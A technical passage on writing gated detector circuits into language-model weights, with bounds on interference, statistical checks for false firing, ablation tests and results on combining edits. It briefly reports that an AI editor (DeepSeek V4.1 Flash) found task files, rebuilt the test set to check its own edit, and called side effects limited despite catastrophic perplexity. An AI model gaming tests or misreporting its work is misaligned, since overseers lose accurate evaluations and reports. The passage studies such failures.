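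$$\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\Bigl(1-\frac1\alpha\Bigr)\lVert\delta\rVert ,$$

where $c$ describes how strongly the keys overlap.

This is not true of every edit. The formal assumption only sets upper limits on overlaps, so it permits one feature whose key is perpendicular to all the others. The simplest closed-form edit changes only that feature, however crowded the remaining dimensions are. The lower limit in the proof comes from also assuming that the keys point in random directions.

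For a typical key the conclusion does hold, and the earlier definition of capacity gives the exact amount. If the edited key has whitened capacity $\tilde C$, the smallest possible total of the squared disturbances to all other keys is

$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{\tilde C} - 1\Bigr)\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The total squared disturbance to other features is zero only when the edited feature has its own dimension. Capacities average $1/\alpha$, so if all features have equal capacity, the total is $\alpha - 1$ times the edit's squared size. With Guo's values for Llama 2 7B, $\alpha = 2.1$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the disturbance to each of the 8,600 features is typically about 1.1% of the edit, so a single edit can be nearly, but not perfectly, local.

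Guo then adds up the disturbances and sets a budget of about 13 edits for Llama 2 7B, after which one should retrain the model. This step is much weaker because it assumes that disturbances add linearly, although the proof is for random keys, for which the variance grows in proportion to the number of edits. If disturbances instead grew with the square root of the number of edits, the same inputs would give a budget of about 163. Guo also set the tolerance in the formula with reference to retention on trivia questions, so some of the close agreement between predicted and observed budgets comes from that choice. The agreement is poor for MEMIT. Guo predicts a budget of 38 and states that retention stays above 90% until about 25 edits, but measured retention was 90.4% at 15 edits and 83.7% at 25.

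The dimension count is doubtful too. Guo uses the width of the residual stream, but the matrix that ROME edits in Llama 2 7B takes 11,008 activations as input, enough dimensions for Guo's 8,600 features to fit without overlapping. The figure of 13 therefore doesn't follow, though some overlap is still likely because the model probably stores more than 11,008 facts. Guo acknowledges that real features interact nonlinearly and presents the budget as a guideline, not a limit for each case.

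"General" also has a narrower meaning in this theorem than in editing benchmarks. Guo requires the right value only at one exact key and does not address paraphrases. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* gives better evidence that sparing other facts conflicts in practice with responding to new wordings. That conflict depends on how the engineer chooses $C$ and the target prompts.

### From stored facts to a gated detector

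A ROME edit behaves like an extra unit with a whitened key and no nonlinearity, so it adds its value in proportion to every match, however weak. The gated unit from the previous section adds only 0.6% of its value at an overlap of 0.1, but 35% at 0.6. The gate therefore removes most of the interference from small overlaps, which accumulates over thousands of fact edits. It does little about near-identical keys, so the engineer still has to choose a better key or another layer in those cases.

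Projection also works for a detector's key. The engineer collects stream vectors to protect, sampled after normalisation, and confines the key to directions in which those vectors have almost no component. If the key's dot product with a protected vector is exactly zero, the unit outputs zero, and rescaling by RMSNorm can't change that. Qwen's units multiply two responses, so only one of the two input vectors needs to be confined, and the other can remain the best key for detecting the condition. But the stream has only 896 dimensions, compared with 4,864 for a memory key, so there are fewer suitable directions to choose from.

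A threshold protects inputs less completely than a projection, because readings too weak to trigger the detector alone can add up, as in the Christmas example. A projection makes each protected feature's reading exactly zero, so the reading for any combination of them is also zero. An engineer who relies on the threshold has to test combinations of protected features as well as individual ones.

None of this limits write crosstalk when the condition holds. The engineer can reduce it by making the value perpendicular to the input vectors of chosen later units. In 896 dimensions, a nonzero value can be perpendicular to at most 895 independent vectors, which is fewer than the number of units in one MLP layer, so this only makes sense for the few units where a small shift would matter.

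The choice of token also affects how well protection works. Fact edits usually act at the last token of a distinctive name, whereas the antonym detector acts at the end of a prompt, where many tasks look alike. When Liu, Liu and Li moved their edits on Llama 3 8B from the subject to the last token of the prompt, success after 300 edits fell from 96.8% to 54.7%, even with the penalty on changes to earlier edits. The last token is often a common word such as "is", so different facts have similar memory keys. A detector that can read its condition at a more distinctive token, and let attention carry the result forward, has less overlap to remove.

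## Checking the detector and the host after insertion

Even with a carefully chosen key and value, an engineer can only predict how the circuit will behave. Six checks test that prediction. The first three come before the tests of the whole host because they mainly need the detector's readings and are easy to repeat.

| Check | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| Held-out inputs and new wordings | The detector recognises the examples or their format and misses other cases |
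| Ordinary text | The gate leaks, or opens where the condition doesn't hold |
| Closely related concepts | The key responds to a whole family of conditions |
| Host perplexity | The edit damages the host on text in general |
| Unrelated tasks | The edit damages abilities that ordinary text rarely uses |
| Removing the circuit | Something other than the circuit produces the result |

Each check compares the edited host with the original under identical settings. *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI models that edit weights, loads the two hosts in separate fresh processes so that nothing except the edit carries over from the editing session.

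### Held-out inputs and new wordings

For each new case where the condition holds, the engineer records whether the detector fired and whether the host then behaved as intended. A wrong answer alone doesn't prove that the detector failed to fire, because it may have fired and added a value that didn't help, as probably happened in the scripted arithmetic edits.

Testing on held-out inputs shows whether an edited host has only memorised answers. In one experiment, Skianis and Likas gave Gemini 4 Argon a one-sentence description of the task and the test inputs without their answers. Gemini supplied the answers, and all six edited hosts scored 100% on those inputs. On 30 inputs that Gemini had not seen, accuracy was 7% for antonyms, 17% for capitals and 0% for translation. It was 87% for past tenses and 100% for the two arithmetic tasks, where Gemini could write a rule into the weights.

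Inputs used to choose an edit are no longer held out. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, let GPT-6 Astra try candidate edits to Qwen3.5 models on development questions. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the best candidate raised accuracy on development maths questions from 54.7% to 84.4%, but lowered it on the separate test from 97.70% to 97.35%. The unedited scores show that the two sets differed greatly in difficulty, so selection isn't the only possible explanation. Selection inflates scores even when the sets are equally hard. On 64 questions that a host gets right half the time, chance alone moves the score by about 6 points. The best of 20 useless edits would then appear to gain about 12 points, if their errors were independent. Similarly, if an engineer picks a key from hundreds using one set of saved activations, its error rates will look too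 good until the engineer measures them on new text.

The new cases should vary the wording, since the edited hosts mostly failed when "Q:" and "A:" replaced "Input:" and "Output:". They should also vary what comes before the condition. Adding one worked example before the query lowered the accuracy of every edited host by 5 to 18 points, although an example should make the task easier. Skianis and Likas attribute this to the detectors, which the editors had fitted to prompts with no text before the query.

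If an AI agent makes the edit, it must not have access to the test cases. One open-weight editor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found the task files on the computer, rebuilt the test set and used it to check its edit. Skianis and Likas discarded that run.

### Firing on ordinary text

Next, the engineer runs the host on ordinary text and records how strongly the detector responds at each token. If a gated unit has no sharp threshold, the engineer also has to define when it fires, for example when it adds more than 10% of its value. For the scripted unit described earlier, this cutoff corresponds to a match of about 0.34.

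A sample with no firings doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the detector fires on a fraction $p$ of independent samples, the chance of seeing no firings in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If the detector doesn't fire falsely on any of $n$ independent samples, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that its false-firing rate is below about $3/n$, because any higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.035% of tokens, the rate predicted earlier for a threshold of 0.8, takes about 8,600 independent samples without a false firing. One false firing raises the bound to $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. If the engineer changes the key in response to a false firing, the next test needs new text.

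A small sample of ordinary text gives only a weak bound on how often a detector fires there. Skianis and Likas compared the average change that each edit made to the stream at the end of 32 task prompts with the average change at the end of 32 Wikipedia passages. The change on task prompts was typically 207 times as large for edits that wrote a gated unit, and 39 times as large for edits that kept the existing keys and changed only the values. These ratios are good evidence that the gates are usually closed on ordinary text, but a detector that fires on 5% of passages has a 19% chance of not firing on any of the 32. Even if a detector fired on none of them, that would only bound its firing rate at about 9%.

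The bound also applies only to the kind of text in the sample. A detector that never fires on a sample of Wikipedia text could still fire often on source code or chat logs.

### Why neighbouring tokens are not independent

The formula assumes independent samples, but tokens from the same passage are not independent. They share a topic, and attention copies information from the same earlier words into many later positions. If a passage about December puts the "Christmas" detector close to its threshold at one token, it probably does so at the next few dozen tokens too. False firings therefore come in clusters, and a sample of a few long passages can easily contain none.

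Dependence between tokens can make the bound on a detector's firing rate much weaker. The perplexity test that Skianis and Likas used covers 12,288 tokens in 24 windows of 512. If a detector stayed silent on all of them and the tokens were independent, the upper bound on its firing rate would be 0.024%. If the detector instead fires at every token of a window or at none, there are only 24 samples and the bound is about 12%. The effective number of samples may be even lower, since the windows are consecutive and several can come from one article.

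Between these extremes, a standard approximation for clustered samples divides the number of tokens by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho ,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens per window and $\rho$ is the correlation between firings at two tokens of the same window. A correlation of only 0.05 reduces the 12,288 tokens to about 460 effective samples and raises the bound to 0.65%. However, the engineer can't measure this correlation when there are no firings.

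Counting passages is safer. The engineer draws each passage from a different document and notes whether the detector fires anywhere in it. If it doesn't fire in any of 3,000 passages, at most about 0.1% of similar passages contain a false firing. If the passages have equal length, the rate per token can't exceed this figure either, because a passage can't have more false firings than tokens.

If the sample contains some firings, the engineer can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) resample whole sequences to estimate the uncertainty in their attention-score statistics. Resampling doesn't work for a sample with no firings, because every resample also contains none.

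Repeating a test doesn't create independent samples either. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark of weight-space programming, reports a test of software that flags agents for cheating. The software raised no false alarms in 90 trials, which consisted of 30 honest scripts run three times each. Each script behaved identically in all three trials, so the sample size is 30. This puts the false-alarm rate below about 10%, rather than the roughly 3% that 90 independent trials would suggest.

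### Firing on closely related concepts

The sample of near misses described earlier, such as December passages without Christmas, needs its own bound, because a clean general sample may contain hardly any of them.

IWIBench uses three types of control that suit a detector. General controls cover unrelated questions, nearby controls cover neighbouring concepts, and override controls check that an explicit instruction still works. For example, a model edited to use French by default must still answer in English when asked. For the antonym unit, nearby controls could ask for synonyms or capitals in the Input/Output format, and an override control could ask the host to repeat the word. The keys that Skianis and Likas examined would probably do badly on these controls, since most also responded strongly to the other tasks.

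To measure side effects, von Csefalvay and colleagues take the controls that the original host answers correctly and count how many the edited host still gets right. Newly correct answers therefore can't offset answers that became wrong, as they can in a net score. Each editor in the table made 30 edits to Google's Gemma 3 4B, one per task. The original host got 104 of the 551 target questions right.

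| Editor | Target questions right, of 551 | Controls still right, of 2,288 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium reasoning | 284 | 2,222 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 251 | 2,268 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 115 | 2,060 |
| GLM 5.3 | 85 | 2,288 |

None of GLM's 30 edits broke a control, but only one improved the target score, so perfect retention can mean that an edit does very little. DeepSeek's edits broke 228 controls for a net gain of 11 target answers. With an average of about 76 controls per edit, an edit that breaks none of them could still break up to about 4% of similar questions.

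### Host perplexity and the size of the edit

An edit can succeed at its task and still ruin the host model. After one of Gemini's edits, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 named the last letter of a word correctly 99.3% of the time, but its perplexity rose from 4.8 to over 10,000. The editor's own account isn't reliable evidence of how much damage an edit did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the capitals of 235 countries into a smaller Qwen model, which then scored 100% on the task but had a perplexity above $10^{35}$. In its final report, DeepSeek described the side effects as limited.

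Across all the models in their study, Skianis and Likas found that larger edits were more likely to raise perplexity:

| Weights changed | Edits | Edits that raised perplexity by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100,000 | 44 | 0 |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 41 | 4 |
| Above 10 million | 14 | 5 |

A one-unit detector falls well within the first row. By the $3/n$ rule, the true rate for such edits could still be as high as about 7%, and the edits are not fully independent because the same few editors made them. Edit size is also only a rough guide. An edit of 118 million weights left Mistral 7B's perplexity unchanged at 7.7, while in another run a single weight of about 2,600 in the last layer of the small Qwen model pushed perplexity above $10^{12}$.

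Small edits can also do damage that doesn't show up in perplexity. The 16 runs mentioned earlier that lost an average of 13 points on other tasks were all Gemini's, and two of them each edited only 4,478 weights. The table compares the average side effects of different methods on the same host, the small Qwen model.

| Method | Perplexity (originally 17.34) | ARC-Easy (originally 66.5%) | Loss on other tasks |
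|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.36 | 66.8% | 5.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.38 | 66.7% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.52 | 67.9% | 7.3 points |
| Full fine-tuning | 17.48 | 66.9% | 11.1 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.83 | 66.7% | 12.9 points |

This is because perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens. If a circuit fires at a fraction $q$ of tokens and each firing adds $L$ nats to the loss, perplexity is multiplied by $e^{qL}$. Adding 5 nats makes the correct token about 150 times less likely, but a circuit that did this at one token in a thousand would raise perplexity only from 17.34 to 17.43. The circuit would have to fire at about 1% of all tokens to raise perplexity by 5%.

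Damage from the gated edits is even harder to detect with this test, because their gates open on Input/Output prompts, which Wikipedia articles almost never contain. On that text $q$ is close to zero, so a larger sample of Wikipedia wouldn't help. ARC-Easy doesn't reveal the damage either, because its science questions don't use the format that opens the gates.

Perplexity also lets better predictions at some tokens offset worse ones at others. KL divergence between the original and edited predictions avoids this because it is never negative. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which edits weights to stop models reproducing memorised text, measures KL divergence on random contexts, much as Chawla and Dhiman did for LM². KL divergence is a more sensitive test of whether a circuit is silent, but it still misses any effect that the sampled text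 doesn't trigger.

### Performance on unrelated tasks

The engineer should test the host on some tasks that share the trigger's format and some that don't. Damage on the first group suggests that the gate opens too often. If the damage also appears on tasks where the detector doesn't fire, it more likely comes from the overwritten unit or another part of the edit. Skianis and Likas used 60 questions from each of the five other tasks for the first group, and 200 questions from ARC-Easy for the second.

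The host needs a separate test on the tokens the circuit produces. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* uses "same-target controls", which test the model in other contexts where the edited token is the right answer. If an antonym circuit often produces "cold", the engineer can test the host on ordinary sentences that should end in "cold". A failure would suggest that the edit has changed how the host handles the word itself.

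WeightBench penalizes side effects by multiplying its overall score by $e^{-2.23D}$, where $D$ is the fractional fall in performance on held-out benchmarks. A 10% fall therefore lowers the score by a fifth. Gains on those benchmarks can't offset losses elsewhere. A 13-point loss would reduce the score by about a quarter, but only if the benchmarks contained the damaged tasks. Marasini and colleagues give MMLU, a general-knowledge test, as an example of a held-out benchmark, and it could easily miss damage that appears only in Input/Output prompts.

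### Removing the circuit

The last check is whether the circuit produces the result. The engineer needs four versions of the host: the original, one with the complete edit, one with only the circuit, and one with only the edit's other changes. If the circuit produces the result alone and the result disappears without it, the circuit is responsible. If the circuit and the other changes each produce the result alone, the edit contains two solutions, and removing just one will appear to have no effect.

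Skianis and Likas ran a version of this test on 47 edits with a recognisable part, either a gated key-value unit or a change to the values alone. They applied that part and the rest of the edit separately, and counted either one as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the full edit's accuracy.

| Result | Edits |
|---|---|
| The recognisable part was the whole edit | 28 |
| Other weights changed too, but the recognisable part was sufficient | 9 |
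| The other changes were sufficient | 5 |
| Neither part was sufficient alone | 5 |

The recognisable part was therefore enough in 37 of 47 edits, but 28 of those edits changed nothing else. Among the 19 that also changed other weights, it was enough in only 9. In five of the 19, all by Gemini, the other changes produced the result, so someone reading the weights could have found a convincing detector and wrongly credited it. Across Gemini's 12 edits with key-value units, average accuracy was 91.9% for the complete edits and 52.7% for the units alone.

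The same test helps locate side effects. If restoring the circuit's original weights doesn't bring back the host's performance on other tasks, the damage comes from the rest of the edit. The engineer can also add random numbers to the same weights, matching the overall size of the edit. If this does as much harm as the real edit, the harm probably comes from disturbing those weights at all. Skianis and Likas used such random edits to check that the changes they measured in the stream were specific to the intended edit.

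### Verifying an edit by reading the weights

Comparing the edited checkpoint with the original can show exactly which parameters changed, but determining what those parameters do is much harder. For the one-unit antonym edit, the comparison should find at most 2,688 differences, and any beyond that need an explanation.

WeightBench tests several skills that this requires, using 42 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74 out of 1 at identifying properties of a network from its weights without running it, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.93. They scored 0.40 and 0.57 at repairing networks without harming other abilities, although GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks. In another set of tasks, models had to judge whether an edit was impossible because the host lacked the necessary knowledge, or just difficult. Three Claude models averaged between 0.49 and 0.50, about the same as random guessing,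 and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.26. A reviewer who can describe a network may therefore still be unable to tell from its weights whether an edit can work.

These scores are rough because each model attempted a task only once or twice, with a single random seed. Runs that the software flagged for possible cheating score zero until a person reviews them. Nobody had reviewed any, so the true scores may be higher.

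A reader can describe a network's weights correctly but misinterpret them, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the audit in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Claude read the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, it correctly found that the outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When the outputs were reordered, Claude still found the groups in their new positions, but it named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order and got all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted wrong.

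Claude's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. It was 70% confident that a satellite-image classifier was for classifying photographs of animals, and it labelled the output for trees "frog". In another case it examined 10 of 78 hidden units and reported a pattern that disappeared in the audit's calculation for all 78. Someone checking a detector could make the same mistake by following its output to a few later units and assuming the rest respond the same way.

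The audit covers one model, mostly with one run per test, and doesn't test editing. A reader that can run code could calculate the effect on every later unit, which would remove some of these errors. The audit's controls are still useful when a language model reviews a circuit. The engineer can withhold the circuit's intended purpose, reorder the units, and include a copy with scrambled weights. If the reviewer describes the same detector in the scrambled copy, its description shouldn't count as evidence. Claude failed a similar test because it still guessed CIFAR-10 for a scrambled network, though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%.

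Inspection can sometimes prove that a unit never fires, which no sample can do. Some WeightBench tasks require such proofs before an agent removes units. If each input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the largest possible reading for a key $w$ is

$$\sum_i \bigl(\max(w_i,0)\,u_i + \min(w_i,0)\,l_i\bigr) .$$

A ReLU unit can never fire if an upper bound on its weighted input, plus its bias, is zero or less. For a detector in a language model, this bound is usually too loose to be useful. After RMSNorm, leaving aside its learned scales, a residual stream vector in Qwen2.5-0.5B has length $\sqrt{896}$, so the bound on the reading from a key of length 1 is 29.9. The feature the key is meant to detect gives a reading of about 4.2 when fifty features are active. A threshold high enough for the bound to rule out false firing would therefore also prevent every correct detection.

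## Adding a second circuit to the same network

Two circuits can each pass every check alone and still fail in the same host. An engineer usually fits each one to a network that doesn't contain the other, so nobody has tested whether one circuit's gate stays closed on the other's inputs, or how the host behaves when both circuits add their values at once.

### One query and two detectors

Suppose a host contains an antonym unit and a unit for capital cities, and both keys respond to the Input/Output format, as most of the keys that Skianis and Likas examined did. Given "Input: hot Output:", the antonym unit fires fully and adds its value $v_A$. The capital unit fires about two-thirds as strongly, so the stream receives

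$$v_A + \tfrac23\, v_C .$$

For "Input: France Output:", the two fractions swap. Suppose also that, at full strength, $v_A$ adds 6 to the score of the right antonym and $v_C$ adds 10 to the score of a capital, and that either increase is enough to produce the right answer when its circuit is the only one inserted. On "hot", the antonym gets 6 and a capital gets 6.7, so the host names a city. On "France", the capital gets 10 and an antonym gets only 4, so the stronger circuit again determines the answer, this time correctly.

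If each unit leaks a fraction $c$ of its value on the other's queries, both tasks still work only when neither value is more than $1/c$ times as strong as the other. This limit is 1.5 for a leak of two-thirds and 20 for a leak of 5%.

The circuits can also change each other's inputs. If the capital unit is in a later layer, it reads a stream that already contains $v_A$, which was absent when the engineer fitted its key. The unit's output grows roughly with the square of its match, so the 67% of $v_C$ it adds on "hot" implies a match of about 0.82. It would add 125% if $v_A$ raised that match by 0.3, and about a quarter if $v_A$ lowered it by the same amount. *FeatCal* (2026) describes the same problem in models merged from several fine-tuned ones. It defines feature drift as the difference between the merged model's features at a layer and the single-task model's, and tracks how this drift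 carries from layer to layer.

A third kind of failure can occur when the second edit changes the embeddings of tokens in the prompt. Every layer then receives a different input, including the layers that hold the first circuit.

### The two-task experiment

Skianis and Likas tested whether Qwen2.5-0.5B could hold two tasks at once. They paired antonyms with capitals, past tenses with doubling a number, and English-to-French translation with adding 7. All queries used the same format, so the host had to identify the task from the input word or number alone. With all 32 worked examples in its prompt, the unedited host averaged 91.0%.

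Skianis and Likas put the two tasks into the host in several ways. In joint runs, an editor or a fine-tuning method received all 32 pairs at once. In sequential runs, it added the second task to a host that already had the first, and the editors had no information about the earlier edit. In summed runs, Skianis and Likas added together the weight changes from two single-task edits. Each task's accuracy comes from a single run on one data split, so small differences may be due to chance.

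| | Fine-tuning, three methods | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate models | 86.4–87.5% | 77.9% | 91.6% |
| Joint | 82.5–83.7% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Sequential | 70.7–74.2% | 72.4% | 77.4% |
| Summed | 44.7–73.6% | 31.6% | 56.3% |

Gemini's figures for separate models and for sums are low partly because its single-task edit for adding 7 had failed. Fine-tuning lost only a few points when both tasks were written together. Both editors wrote the two tasks together by separating them according to the type of input. For antonyms and capitals, Gemini fitted a linear readout of the input type at the last token of the prompt and used it to switch on one of two task vectors in each of layers 12 to 23. The host therefore carries enough information at that token to tell the two tasks apart, although most single-task keys did not use it.

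Summing the edits gave much worse results. Four editors and three pairs make twelve combinations, and in eleven of them both edits had worked alone. The table gives the accuracy on each task after summing.

| Editor | Antonyms, capitals | Past tenses, doubling | Translation, adding 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.5%, 0% | 92.7%, 0% | 82.2%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.2%, 3.5% | 74.2%, 96.5% | 83.7%, 0% |
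| Gemini 4 Argon | 0%, 96.5% | 0.8%, 7.0% | (second edit had failed) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.1%, 4.4% | 89.5%, 88.8% | 82.9%, 0% |

In nine of the eleven combinations, accuracy on one task fell below 8%. In seven of those nine, the other task still scored at least 72%, often exactly what it had scored alone. The example predicts this lopsided failure, although some of the edits used constructions other than gated units. In the other two of the nine, both tasks failed.

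Both successful combinations paired past tenses with doubling. It may help that one task takes words and the other takes numbers, though a difference between inputs helps only if the keys respond to it. Translation and adding 7 differ in the same way, but all three valid combinations of them failed.

Fable's three summed models each scored 0% on one task, but these failures were hard to detect from perplexity, which was at most 17.6, compared with 17.3 for the unedited host.

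Gradient-trained updates interfere too. Summing two full fine-tunes or two LoRAs mostly kept one task and lost the other. Only the rank-one updates partly combined, averaging 73.6%. In a separate experiment, *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026) combined an update for number theory with one for counting and probability. With both at full strength, the gain in number theory disappeared, and accuracy on algebra fell from 61.3% to about 50%.

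### When the first circuit is still intact

A second edit can interfere with the first without overwriting it. In four of the editors' six sequential runs, the second edit changed none of the weight matrices that the first had changed, yet accuracy on the first task still fell. It fell by 4, 17 and 55 points in Astra's three runs, and from 90.5% to 0% in Gemini's run with antonyms and capitals.

In that run, Gemini's second edit copied the embeddings of "Country" and "Capital" into the tokens "Input" and "Output". The first layer then received the same vectors for "Input: hot Output:" as for "Country: hot Capital:". The host could already complete prompts about countries and capitals, so the edit scored 96.5% on capitals, but it also turned every antonym query into a question about a capital.

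The antonym units may have stopped firing because their keys no longer matched the altered stream, or they may have fired but the host's response to the new prompt overwhelmed their output. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases. An engineer could tell them apart by comparing the units' activations before and after the second edit, but not by comparing the circuit's weights, which the edit leaves unchanged.

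An engineer searching for a free unit for the second circuit could also choose one that the first circuit already uses, because a unit that fires only on Input/Output prompts is nearly silent on ordinary text. To prevent this, the search has to include prompts that trigger the first circuit, or exclude its units by name.

Fine-tuning on adding 7 reduced translation accuracy to between 0.8% and 11.6%, while the antonym and past-tense skills mostly survived their second stage of training. When Skianis and Likas reversed the order, accuracy on the task trained first fell to between 0% and 39%. They ran the editors in only one order, so the editors' results might also depend on which circuit is added first.

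### Repairing the earlier keys

Skianis and Likas then repeated Gemini's sequential runs with a prompt that told it the host already carried an edit. They also gave it the sixteen pairs the edit was based on and explained that both tasks would be scored, but did not tell it where the edit was. For comparison, they used fine-tuning with replay, in which the second stage trains on the pairs for both tasks.

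| Pair | First task before the second edit | Both tasks, editor not told | Both tasks, editor told | Best fine-tuning with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, capitals | 90.5% | 0%, 96.5% | 90.0%, 86.0% | 88.4%, 83.3% |
| Past tenses, doubling | 96.0% | 87.1%, 100% | 96.0%, 93.7% | 93.5%, 100% |
| Translation, adding 7 | 85.3% | 55.8%, 95.1% | 85.3%, 99.3% | 72.1%, 78.5% |

Gemini now kept its performance on the first task almost perfectly and averaged 91.7% over the six tasks, compared with 83.6% to 84.4% for the fine-tuning methods with replay. Most of its lead comes from the third pair, where its first edit was already better than the fine-tuned models. On the second pair, the best fine-tuned model was two points ahead. Only Gemini had this extra information, and the results again come from one run per pair on one split.

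In each run, Gemini first found the earlier edit by comparing the host's weights with the original checkpoint, then tested how it responded to inputs for the new task. For the first two pairs it found keys that opened on the shared format. It repaired them as follows:

| Pair | Change to the first circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, capitals | New keys for 12 of 13 units; all values kept | 16 unused MLP units |
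| Past tenses, doubling | New $W_{\text{gate}}$ vectors for all 22 units; all values kept; earlier attention edits in layers 14 to 23 rewritten | 446 unused MLP units |
| Translation, adding 7 | None | 6 new MLP units |

Nearly all the new units in the first two rows had keys that responded to the type of input. In the third row, the translation circuit needed no repair. Four of that row's new units, in layers 0 and 1, made the tokens after a number resemble "+7 =", so the host could use its own ability to add. The other two, in layer 15, corrected the carry.

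Changing the keys makes sense because it stops the unwanted output at its source. If the repaired antonym key has a match of only 0.2 on capital queries, the gated unit described earlier adds about 3% of $v_A$ there instead of two-thirds. The two circuits can then work together with their values unchanged, even if one value is 30 times as strong as the other.

Changing the values instead can cancel the leak on average. In the two-unit example, new values $u_A$ and $u_C$ must satisfy $u_A + \tfrac23 u_C = v_A$ on antonym queries and $\tfrac23 u_A + u_C = v_C$ on capital queries. The solution is

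$$u_A = 1.8\,v_A - 1.2\,v_C, \qquad u_C = 1.8\,v_C - 1.2\,v_A .$$

If $v_A$ and $v_C$ are perpendicular and of equal length, the new values are about 2.2 times as long, so any variation in the gates causes an error about 2.2 times as large. The more alike the two gates are, the longer the values must be. When the gates respond identically to both tasks, no choice of values can separate the tasks.

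The repair required the original checkpoint and examples of the first task. An engineer can make both available by storing each circuit's unit numbers, keys, values and test prompts when inserting it. The test prompts then serve as negative examples for the next circuit's key, and as a regression test once that circuit is inserted.

### Testing for interference between two circuits

The engineer can compare four versions of the host: unedited, with each circuit alone, and with both. Let $\ell_0$, $\ell_A$, $\ell_C$ and $\ell_{AC}$ be their next-token scores. If the circuits' effects simply add up, then

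$$\ell_{AC} = \ell_A + \ell_C - \ell_0 .$$

In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) applied this comparison to pairs of fine-tuning updates. They measured how far the merged model's predictions departed from the additive ones, then divided that by how far the merged model had moved from the original. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, updates for code and safety interfered more than updates for code and maths. The gap was 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but only 0.1 on maths prompts, so a test on the wrong prompts could miss the interference.

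The gap also depended on the prompt template. On a separate set of code prompts it was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when those prompts were put into the template from the updates' training data, and was 12.5 with an unfamiliar chat template. Zhu and colleagues cite a companion study that attributes the reduction to the denominator of the ratio, which suggests that the familiar template made the interference look smaller without removing it. With format-keyed detectors, both gates open in the familiar template, so an engineer needs to test the circuits both inside and outside it.

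Additivity also doesn't guarantee that both circuits work. In the "hot" example, the scores of 6 and 6.7 add exactly as the formula predicts, but the host still gives the wrong answer. The comparison detects circuits that change each other's inputs, but ordinary accuracy tests are needed to detect circuits that compete.

### More than a thousand gated edits

Gated edits can coexist in much larger numbers if their keys are distinct. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, add up to 1,301 facts to a single MLP layer. Each edit has an address $a_i$, which determines when it applies, and a write vector $u_i$, which it adds. If $h$ is the memory key entering the output matrix $W$, and $\bar h$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the layer computes

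$$Wh + \sum_i \phi\bigl(\beta_i\,(a_i\cdot\bar h - \tau_i)\bigr)\,u_i .$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a threshold, $\beta_i$ sets how sharply the gate opens, and $\phi$ is a sigmoid that outputs exactly zero for very small values. The method trains each address to respond to paraphrases of its own request and to reject questions about other facts on the same subject. It then adjusts the addresses and thresholds using activations from text the host generates. Once the gates are fixed, it solves for all the write vectors together, starting from a regularised version of the two-unit calculation above.

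When the keys left out the entity in the request, 632 edits shared only 179 distinct addresses. Keys based on the full request gave each edit its own address and raised the share of test writes that reached the right edit from 69.8% to 99.8%.

On three hosts with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ALOE produced the new answer for 95.5% to 99.9% of the original requests and left at least 98.1% of out-of-scope answers unchanged. But it answered only 22% to 47% of reworded requests correctly. In a sample from one host, the gate opened to an average of 0.86 on original requests and 0.06 on reworded ones. Narrow addresses kept the edits from interfering with each other but missed many reworded requests.

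### Packing many small networks into one

The theory of computation in superposition concerns how many circuits can share a network if an engineer designs them all to fit together. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) proposes a way to place $T$ small networks inside one larger network that has too few neurons to give each small network its own. The method assigns each small network a random subspace of the residual stream and represents each small-network neuron by several neurons in the large network. Averaging over those copies recovers the original neuron's output even if another circuit disturbs a few of them.

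Bushnaq and Mendel's original calculation underestimated how errors grow over several layers. The 2025 sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrects this with a different arrangement for networks without a residual stream. It copies each small neuron into $S$ large ones and lets small neurons from two circuits share at most one large neuron. One active circuit can therefore disturb another's reading by at most $1/S$ of its signal. The arrangement also changes which circuits share neurons at each layer, so the same pairs don't keep interfering.

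Let each circuit have $d$ neurons per layer, let the large network have $D$, and let $z$ circuits be active at once. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, with a typical error that scales as $\sqrt{zd/D}$. In the next layer, some of this noise returns to the active circuits. From layer 2 onward, their error at layer $l$ scales as

$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}} .$$

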